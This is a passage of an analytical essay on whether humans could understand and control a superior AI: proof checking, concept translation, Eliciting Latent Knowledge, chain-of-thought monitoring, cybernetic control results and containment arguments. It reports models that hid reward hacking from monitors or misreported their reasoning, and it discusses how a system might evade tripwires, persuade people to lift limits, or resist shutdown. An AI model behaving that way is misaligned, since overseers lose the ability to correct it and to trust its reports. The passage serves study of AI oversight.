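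Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and used the machine only to check the cases, but people had to recover much of the Riemann proof's strategy from the code. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct.

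Taken literally, the second complaint applies to every long proof. Several independent checkers had gone through every inference in this one, and most published mathematics has not been checked that thoroughly. The complaint about responsibility is stronger. A reader who wants to know why a step is there, or whether it would work for a similar problem, cannot find out from a checker.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician can in principle work through an intelligible proof herself, so she doesn't have to take the theorem on someone else's word. If she can't follow the proof, she has to rely on the machine.

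That difference is real in principle but smaller in practice. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust each other's results outside their own fields, and that published proofs commonly contain gaps and small mistakes. Relying on readers also has a weakness, which was illustrated on the day of Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it appeared, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo had not planned to release the draft for another year.

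People who accept the machine check can agree with nearly everything De Toffoli and Duede say about the value of intelligible proofs. The dispute is largely about what should be called a "proof", and a supervisor does not need to settle it. The check is enough if she only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but to use its ideas on a new problem she needs the understanding that mathematicians are still working towards.

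### Work without an agreed specification

The Riemann proof refutes premise 3 for one kind of work, because people checked it without understanding it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But people can test a result this way only if they can say exactly what would count as success.

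Specifying what to prove is harder than it looks, even for simple software. Suppose a company asks for a program that puts a list of names in alphabetical order, and requires a proof that the output is always in order. A program that deletes every name passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but a whole app would need far more.

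A plan for the physical world adds another difficulty. Lean can check a proof that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes, but the proof has to assume something about how steel, wind and soil behave. If the soil is softer than the engineers assumed, the bridge may fall even though the proof is valid. People can reduce this risk by testing the soil, which a formal check can't do.

Many plans also lack an agreed goal. Suppose a superior mind designs a transport system for a city and proves that, in a detailed model, no other design leads to fewer road deaths. That design might prevent anyone from leaving home. The residents could add conditions about travel times, cost, noise and access to hospitals, but somebody has to think of each one, and they will disagree about how many minutes of travel a quieter street is worth. They can't settle that disagreement with a theorem, which only establishes what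 follows from a weighting they have already chosen.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis needed only two exceptions, the negative even numbers and 1, and an expert's first version left one of them out. A specification for a city might need thousands of exceptions. An AI system could draft it, but people would have to read the draft and decide whether it described the city they wanted.

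## Whether a superior mind's concepts can be translated into human ones

People can judge a superior mind's draft or explanation only if they understand the concepts in it. This seems possible with the Riemann proof, because mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in it. A mind that thought in concepts no person had ever used would be harder to follow, unless it could put them into human terms or people could learn them.

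### Whether a language could be untranslatable

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. His main argument is roughly this:

1. If some beings thought in wholly different concepts, their language would consist mostly of true sentences that we could not translate into ours.
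2. To make sense of this, we would have to understand what it is for their sentences to be true without translating them.
3. We have no such understanding. We explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

Therefore, we cannot make sense of beings with wholly different concepts.

Davidson also doubted that we could show that someone's concepts partly differ from ours. Suppose a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is a different type of sailing boat. If her eyesight is good, you will probably decide that she uses the word "yawl" differently, not that she is wrong about the boat. To interpret someone's words, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true. If some disagreement remains, Davidson says, no evidence can force us to attribute it to their concepts rather than their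 beliefs.

This argument concerns what we could recognise as a language, but we can have evidence that a mind has worked something out without translating anything it says. For example, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, doesn't use language, but people can tell it knows something about chess because it wins. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes a different step, arguing that people could have different conceptual schemes even if every language could be translated.

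In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson that people whose mental age never rises above nine cannot grasp some truths that other adults can, so beings far above us could presumably grasp truths that we cannot. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this explains why Davidson's conclusion seems wrong but does not answer his argument for it, which was about truth and translation.

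Edward offers a different example. A child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player resigned. The players show on the board that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. Suppose tests show that the child never will. The explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as a king and a move. So there could be truths that someone could state in our language but we could not understand, and Davidson can accept this.

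Translation could fill the kind of gap McGinn's cognitive closure describes, where a supervisor lacks a concept. It would not help a supervisor who, like the child, has every concept but can't follow how they fit together.

### Why different minds might form the same concepts

John Wentworth argues that checking is not always easier than finding, but he is more hopeful about translating concepts. His "natural abstraction hypothesis" holds that different minds learning about the same world will settle on similar summaries of it, and that these include most of the concepts people use every day. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how a balloon will behave, because collisions quickly scramble the other details. Any mind predicting the balloon's behaviour would find the same few numbers useful.

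Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out conditions under which two minds must agree. Suppose Anna watches 10,000 tosses of a bent coin and Ben watches another 10,000. Each can estimate the coin's bias, the proportion of tosses that land heads, to within about one percentage point. Someone who already knows the bias can't predict Ben's tosses any better by seeing Anna's.

Now suppose a machine summarises the tosses by some other quantity, which Anna and Ben could each work out from their own tosses. If this quantity could still vary once the bias was fixed, Anna's tosses would give us information about Ben's even when we knew the bias. They don't, so the bias must determine the quantity. If the machine's quantity also captures all the information that Anna's tosses give about Ben's, it determines the bias by the same reasoning. Each summary can then be translated into the other, at least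 approximately.

This result applies only to summaries that meet its conditions, and a superior mind may use summaries that don't. People ignore individual molecules partly because they can't track them, and a mind that could track more detail would have less reason to summarise as we do. A natural summary may also be too large for a person to grasp. While three numbers are enough to describe the air in a balloon, the best summary of a national economy might need three thousand.

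### Whether AI systems settle on the same representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a related proposal about neural networks. A network represents each photograph or sentence as a long list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text. For a photograph with a caption, for example, they checked whether the photographs that the image network treated as most similar to it were also the ones whose captions the language network treated as most similar to its caption. The overlap grew as the networks got larger.

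"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, which it names after Plato's ideal reality. But the measured overlap between networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement, and the paper leaves open how much of the remaining difference is noise.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two ideas that give reason to expect some convergence: that training favours simple representations, and that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. Later tests have weakened the hypothesis that representations converge. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent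 similarity disappeared, although networks still tended to represent the same inputs as close neighbours.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On one measure of similarity, trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' common design, and training made them less alike. The paper concludes that models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. It compares them to mammal species, which detect edges in much the same way but plan and move very differently.

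For supervision, the reasoning matters more than the inputs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested whether models represent the consequences of actions similarly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends on the data as well as the model. Networks may agree with one another, and with us, because they all learned from human writing and photographs. If so, their agreement is weak evidence about a mind that learned in some other way.

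AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network. This supports Wentworth's hypothesis but doesn't show what else AlphaZero had learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They had some reason to think such concepts existed, because in one layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and positions from grandmasters' games in only 7,857.

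AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and its network turns each position into a list of thousands of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They searched for a second list of numbers, *v*, such that at every step

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the inequality holds, the good plan has at least as much of whatever *v* measures as the bad one. For plans meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among all the lists that met these conditions, they chose as a candidate concept the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and discards irrelevant information.

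They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of positions illustrating the concept. They eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates because they found no suitable version. Where they found one, they trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. To test whether a concept was new, they tried to reconstruct *v* from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

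An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Dommaraju Gukesh and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

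| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. One concept involved preparing a long-term sacrifice with a quiet move. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural".

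The experiment had four participants, so it can show that such teaching is possible but not how often it would work. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant. But if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise.

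The filtering matters more for the question of alien concepts. It would have removed any concept that only the final version of AlphaZero could use before any grandmaster saw it. The experiment therefore shows that humans can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, but it could not have shown that they can learn all of it. The researchers describe in words what the grandmasters learned, but warn that these descriptions may miss part of each concept.

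### What Go players learned from machines

Go provides evidence from many more players. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of their decisions stayed much the same for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories.

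*Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which players' decisions improved by about two percentage points within two years of a strong program becoming freely available. Young players improved the most. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, so the programs probably caused the improvement.

These studies can't easily separate understanding from imitation. Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to score the moves, so a player who memorised the moves it scored highest would do better without knowing why they worked. But professionals also began to play more new moves, and these became linked to better decisions, although before AlphaGo new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones. Players who only memorised moves could not have improved much in positions they had never studied.

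The ideas of Go programs also turned out to be less foreign than they first seemed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018 but soon settled down, and no new family of openings appeared. Self-taught programs had rediscovered much of what people already played. Beheim adds that AlphaGo's style would have looked revolutionary in 1916 and totally alien in feudal Japan. Such ideas became familiar without any change in human brains, as quantum physics did.

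Learners can also pass on what a machine has found. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,155 people played puzzles that required them to accept early losses to reach large rewards later. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups found this strategy unaided. In 15 other groups, three machines that knew the strategy took part in the first of five "generations", and each later generation learned from the one before. People in nine of these groups were still using the strategy in the last generation. In each generation after the first, between 30 and 50 per cent of players mentioned it in their written descriptions of how they played.

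But this strategy can be stated in one sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions but have not yet learned to recognize the protein features it relies on.

### An explainer that reports what people would believe

An AI system might help by explaining itself or a more capable system. Davidson considered a similar arrangement, in which we can translate the language of Saturn, and Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, which we can't. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating Plutonian.

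The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a version of this problem for AI. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owner watches through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal model might represent the theft even though the video looks normal. The owner therefore trains a "reporter" to read this internal model and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" She rewards it for correct answers when she knows the truth.

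Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what the system's internal model represents. A "human simulator" reports what the owner would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answer wherever her beliefs are correct, which includes every case she can mark reliably. If the video misleads her about a missing diamond, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. She could bring in experts to mark harder cases, but a simulator could learn to predict the experts' beliefs instead.

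The centre's researchers considered many ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and described situations where each could fail. These methods are more likely to work if the system already represents diamonds and cameras much as we do, because translation is then simple and training may well find it. If the system's concepts are unfamiliar, translation could be long and complicated, while predicting what a person would believe would stay about as hard. The problem is therefore worst where Wentworth's hypothesis fails.

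Early experiments give some grounds for hope. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They could often recover the right answer from the models' internal activity when the output was wrong, even on questions harder than those used to develop the method. But the questions involved familiar concepts, such as addition, and the researchers knew the answers.

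### How far people can read a model's thinking

By 2026 researchers had two main ways to see how a language model reached an answer. They could read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, or examine the activity inside the network.

In 2025 OpenAI found that a model monitoring an AI coding system caught much more cheating when it could read the system's reasoning than when it could see only the system's actions. But when OpenAI penalised it for writing about cheating, the system often kept cheating without mentioning it. The same year, Anthropic tested whether models mention in their reasoning that they used a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had evidently relied on one.

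Looking inside a model can show where its explanation of its own reasoning is wrong. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. This is a correct way to add, but the model hadn't used it and had probably learned to describe it from human explanations.

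The researchers could recognise the real method because they knew what addition was and could name its parts. Similarly, people can read a model's written reasoning because models learn to write from human text. If developers reward only correct answers, a model's words could gradually lose their usual meanings, and a model that did more of its thinking internally would write less of it down.

A neural network's internal activity is harder to interpret when it represents something nobody has a word for. Researchers usually work out what a pattern of activity means by looking at the inputs that produce it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that, without a stronger test of what a network represents, people may mistake a chance correlation for a concept.

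If nineteenth-century doctors who knew nothing of germs examined a network that had a concept of them, they might find a pattern that became active for sewers, marshes and hospital wards. They might label it "foul air", which many of them believed caused cholera. The label would fit nearly every example they checked. If the pattern then became active for a glass of clear, odourless water from an infected well, they would probably conclude that the network was wrong and drink the water.

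## Whether control requires understanding

In 1854 London officials took the handle off a water pump in Soho after the physician John Snow showed them that cholera deaths clustered around it. Neither Snow nor the officials knew about the bacterium that causes cholera, but they could still stop people from drinking the water.

According to premise 4, supervision needs understanding, prediction or checking. Snow's case fits this premise because he checked the pump's effects by counting deaths. But he managed while knowing very little about how the disease worked. If a supervisor can always manage with so little knowledge, people might control a superior mind they barely understand. Control theorists and computer scientists have tried to prove general results about how much a controller needs.

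### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Under his law of requisite variety, how well a regulator can do its job depends on how many different actions it can take.

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and each morning somebody turns it to a random one. A caretaker wants it at 0, but she can only leave it alone or turn it four places. If she finds it at 4, 5, 6 or 7, she turns it to 0, 1, 2 or 3. Otherwise she leaves it, so the dial always ends in one of those four positions.

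She can't do better with two responses. The same response to two different starting positions leaves the dial in two different places, so each final position can come from at most two starting positions, one for each response. Eight starting positions must therefore lead to at least four final ones. To bring the dial to 0 every morning, she would need eight responses.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general formula:

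V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes, all measured in bits, so each doubling of the number of possibilities adds one bit. K is buffering, the absorption of disturbances without any action by the regulator. For the dial without buffering, V(E) is at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four positions. If the dial always slipped back from an odd position to the even one below it, K would be one bit, and the caretaker could keep the dial to two positions.

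Supervisors might be able to control a superior mind even though it could presumably think of far more actions than they have responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety applies only when the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, and many safety measures don't work like that. Cutting the power to a computer has the same result whatever the computer was about to do. Supervisors can also reduce the number of disturbances by connecting the system to very little.

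These measures also limit a machine's usefulness, since a machine that is always off does no work. To allow many useful actions while blocking harmful ones, supervisors have to tell them apart. Ashby's law is therefore most restrictive when people want a system to do many different useful things.

### Whether a controller must contain a model

Another result from cybernetics seems to make understanding compulsory. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to the state of some system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. They called regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measured the variation by its entropy:

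H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the probability of each outcome. H is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. Their proof has two steps.

1. In any given state, the best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. If it did, it could use one response more often and the other less, which would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy. Going from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split, for example, lowers H from 0.97 bits to 0.88.
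2. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator may as well always use the same one. So the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system when its actions correspond to the system's states. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses as its main example a thermostat that responds to changes in the outside temperature.

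This kind of model requires hardly any understanding. A bolted door responds the same way to every burglar, so it too counts as a model of burglars. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He argues that the claim is false if making a model means working out a system's variables and structure from information about them. The paper's measure of success is also odd, since a thermostat that kept a bedroom at exactly 5 °C would get a perfect score.

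Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They defend a different version of the idea, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. A regulator could therefore succeed without having worked anything out, because the model may exist only in the observer's description.

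Conant and Ashby also distinguish two kinds of regulation, and this distinction is more useful to a supervisor than their theorem. Under error control, the regulator acts after something has gone wrong. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Under cause control, the regulator responds to whatever would cause the error. If icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body warms up before its blood cools. Error control always leaves some variation, while cause control can in principle be perfect.

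Supervisors who could not understand a system, predict it or check its work in advance would have only error control, which means correcting errors after they occur. This is enough if errors are small, visible and reversible, as when a cow's body corrects a slight chill, but it doesn't help if the first error is a catastrophe.

Control doesn't require complete understanding. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) advises anyone studying a very large system to seek partial knowledge that is "complete within itself" instead of trying to know everything about the system. Engineers design bridges out of girders without considering the atoms, and a child can learn to ride a bicycle knowing only that pushing the pedals turns the wheels.

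A simplified description counts as complete if nothing it leaves out affects what it describes. A bank can calculate tomorrow's balance from today's balance and the payments in between, without knowing what the customer bought. But partial knowledge can mislead. In Ashby's example, someone who knows only that ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases could not predict that they form a solid when mixed.

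The supervisors of a superior mind would like a simple description of it, such as "it keeps to its budget and answers truthfully". They could rely on this description if nothing it left out affected whether the next answer was true. But if the system told the truth only when it expected someone to check, the description would be correct for every answer they had checked and wrong for the others.

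### What no procedure can decide about every program

Other arguments come from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy used in his argument about prediction, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no procedure can tell, for every login program, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which a computer can easily count.

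*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm.

1. Suppose some procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that only calculates. Write a second program that runs *T* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
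3. The second program is harmful if and only if *T* finishes, so the procedure would tell us whether *T* finishes.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can tell us this for every program.

Therefore, no procedure can decide whether every program is harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program it came across. Nobody could then decide, for every possible input, whether even that one system would do harm.

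The proof is valid, but it applies to every supervisor, however intelligent. A superintelligence that had to approve programs could not decide every case either. The result therefore can't support the claim that human cognition in particular is too limited for supervision.

It also leaves open how many individual cases people can decide. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. The best known program with five internal states writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. At the time, nobody had proved that it was the best possible, because about 40 other programs seemed to run for ever but might eventually stop. No general procedure can settle all such questions, but in 2024 an online collaboration worked through the remaining cases, proved that no five-state program runs for longer before stopping,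 and verified the proof with a proof assistant. The task gets harder very quickly as states are added. One six-state program runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps before it stops, so nobody could discover that it stops just by running it.

Engineers also have the advantage of choosing which program to write. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove some restricted programs correct, such as those that schedule trains. They think such proofs could never cover a machine that takes in the state of the world to deal with epidemics or poverty. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, although they wrote it in C, an ordinary programming language.

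Supervisors can also settle for a cautious checker, which approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Such a checker will reject many harmless programs, so it falls short of the standard set by Alfonseca and colleagues, who count a machine as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker. Similarly, no general method can decide for every calculation whether it will finish, but anyone can add a timer that ends a calculation after an hour, even though this will stop some that would have finished later.

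The second step of the proof also assumes that the program has some way to harm people. Engineers can often remove that ability, since a program that isn't connected to a valve can't open it. But when a mind gives people advice, nobody can list all the harmful things it might say. We would face this specification problem even if a procedure could decide every question about programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches missiles. People rightly open apps anyway, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that we could be equally confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt seems reasonable, though not because of the theorem. An ordinary app doesn't search for a way to launch missiles, while a system that can find security flaws by the hundred might discover one that the engineers had missed.

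### Whether an explanation has to be complete

Yampolskiy (2019) claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions made by advanced AI will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that people will be unable to understand some of the completely accurate explanations these systems give.

One of his arguments compares explaining a decision to compressing a computer file. There are 2<sup>N</sup> strings of *N* bits but only 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Similarly, he argues, some decisions will have no accurate explanation shorter than the whole system that made them. But only strings without any pattern can't be shortened, and the counting argument doesn't show that the decisions a supervisor has to judge lack patterns.

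Yampolskiy also imagines an AI system that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide whether to grant a mortgage. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed, but a supervisor may not need them. Suppose the system adds up points and approves anyone who scores at least 50. If the applicant's income and savings are worth 80 points and the other facts together can subtract at most 20, those two facts guarantee approval, so the explanation fully justifies the decision without giving the exact score. If the other facts could subtract 60 points, the same explanation would be inadequate. The supervisor could find this out by asking how many points the other facts can subtract in total.

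A system could also restrict itself to decisions that it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best decisions. That is a real drawback, but supervisors might accept it, for example by choosing a slightly less efficient power station whose design they can follow.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. By that standard, people can hardly understand each other, because nobody's brain has room for a complete copy of someone else's. He accepts that people are "black boxes" too, and can't explain how they recognise faces. Complete understanding may well be impossible, but people work together and supervise one another all the time without it.

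Yampolskiy supports his case with a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, which implies that no agent, human or artificial, can meet a certain strict, deductive standard of comprehending itself. Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. But a system can explain one decision without comprehending its whole mind. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. It doesn't have to describe how it found the idea. The theorem also restricts a superior mind as much as it restricts us, and because it concerns self-comprehension, it doesn't show that one agent can't comprehend another.

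Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI. He grants that a noughts-and-crosses program is completely controllable, but he deliberately focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and holds that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence is at stake. He is right that the burden of proof should not fall only on pessimists. But partial control could still make people much safer, for example by reducing an even chance of extinction to one in a thousand.

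### How people supervise experts

People constantly supervise experts whose work they could not do themselves, as when patients hire surgeons or company boards hire engineers. Economists call the difficulty here the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to do something, but their interests differ, and the principal usually can't see how carefully the agent works or judge the quality of the work.

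One solution is to make payment depend on results. Suppose a builder can save £10,000 by doing the plumbing carelessly. Careful pipes have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the winter and careless ones 50 per cent. If the owner holds back a payment *B* until spring and pays it only if nothing has leaked, the builder does better by being careful when

0.9B − 10,000 > 0.5B

which means that *B* must be more than £25,000. The owner needs to know the odds, but she doesn't need to know anything about how to join pipes.

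This arrangement works because the builder wants money, a leak would show by spring, and he can't easily hide it. An AI system may not want anything that people can withhold, and harm from its work may take decades to appear. Alfonseca and colleagues note that even if it did want a reward, it might not trust people to deliver it, or might worry that they would fail to recognise its success.

Principals also get help from other experts. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but other surgeons set the examinations, review deaths and give second opinions. Without this help, a principal can make serious mistakes. The board of Theranos, a company that claimed to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, included two former US secretaries of state but did not expose the company's false claims. The journalist John Carreyrou exposed them in 2015, with help from former employees who had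 seen the laboratory's work and could tell what was wrong with it.

Surgeons and engineers therefore differ from a superior mind in three ways that matter for control.

- They have rivals of similar ability. A superior mind's only equals might be other AI systems, which may make the same mistakes or cooperate with it.
- Their motives are familiar. Most people want money, respect and to stay out of prison, but developers may not know which goals a system acquired in training.
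- They have something to lose. A surgeon who harms patients may lose her licence or her freedom. The threat of shutdown can influence an AI system only if it wants to keep running, and then it also has a reason to resist.

Developers might reduce some of these differences, for example by having separately trained systems debate each other. In experiments, debate has helped judges but has not made them reliable. So the fact that people manage surgeons is fairly weak evidence that they could manage a superior mind.

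### Limiting what a system can do

Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who treats the control of superintelligence as a principal-agent problem that arises only if three conditions hold. The AI must have different interests from the person who switches it on, and it must want more resources than are held by that person and others who are no stronger. It must also be more powerful than that person, which is different from being more intelligent.

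Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this difference when they deny that superior intelligence by itself defeats control. They think a system becomes powerful mainly because people give it access and let it act, which people can refuse to do. They recommend limiting access, making actions reversible, and adding "circuit breakers" that stop a system automatically when some measurement crosses a limit. For most of the trading day, for example, US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent, whether or not anyone knows why prices are falling.

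Bostrom's list of control methods, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes several others that, if they hold, limit a system without anyone having to judge its reasoning. People can cut off its sensors and connections, run it on inferior hardware, or set tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

But people have to build the limits, and a superior mind might find flaws that the builders missed. It might also persuade someone to lift them, which is why Bostrom thinks even a narrow channel of communication carries some risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe keeping a vastly superior mind in a box as a terrifying prospect. They are optimistic largely because they doubt premise 1. If AI never becomes much more capable than people with AI help, ordinary engineering may well be enough. If it does, their methods would still make an accident less likely, but nobody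 knows how long they would work against a system trying to get round them.

Operators also face pressure to loosen the limits. A system that can only recommend medicines is safer than one that can order them, but letting it place orders will save a hospital time. Each such decision may be sensible at the time, but together they could give the system a great deal of power.

### Why the risk was low in 2026

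Developers of the most capable AI systems already have to argue that they can control those systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that its models cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The company argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, but also considers what would happen if it were present. It calls harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also says it could be wrong, for example if models are better at acting covertly than it believes, or recognise its tests more often.

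METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything from it.

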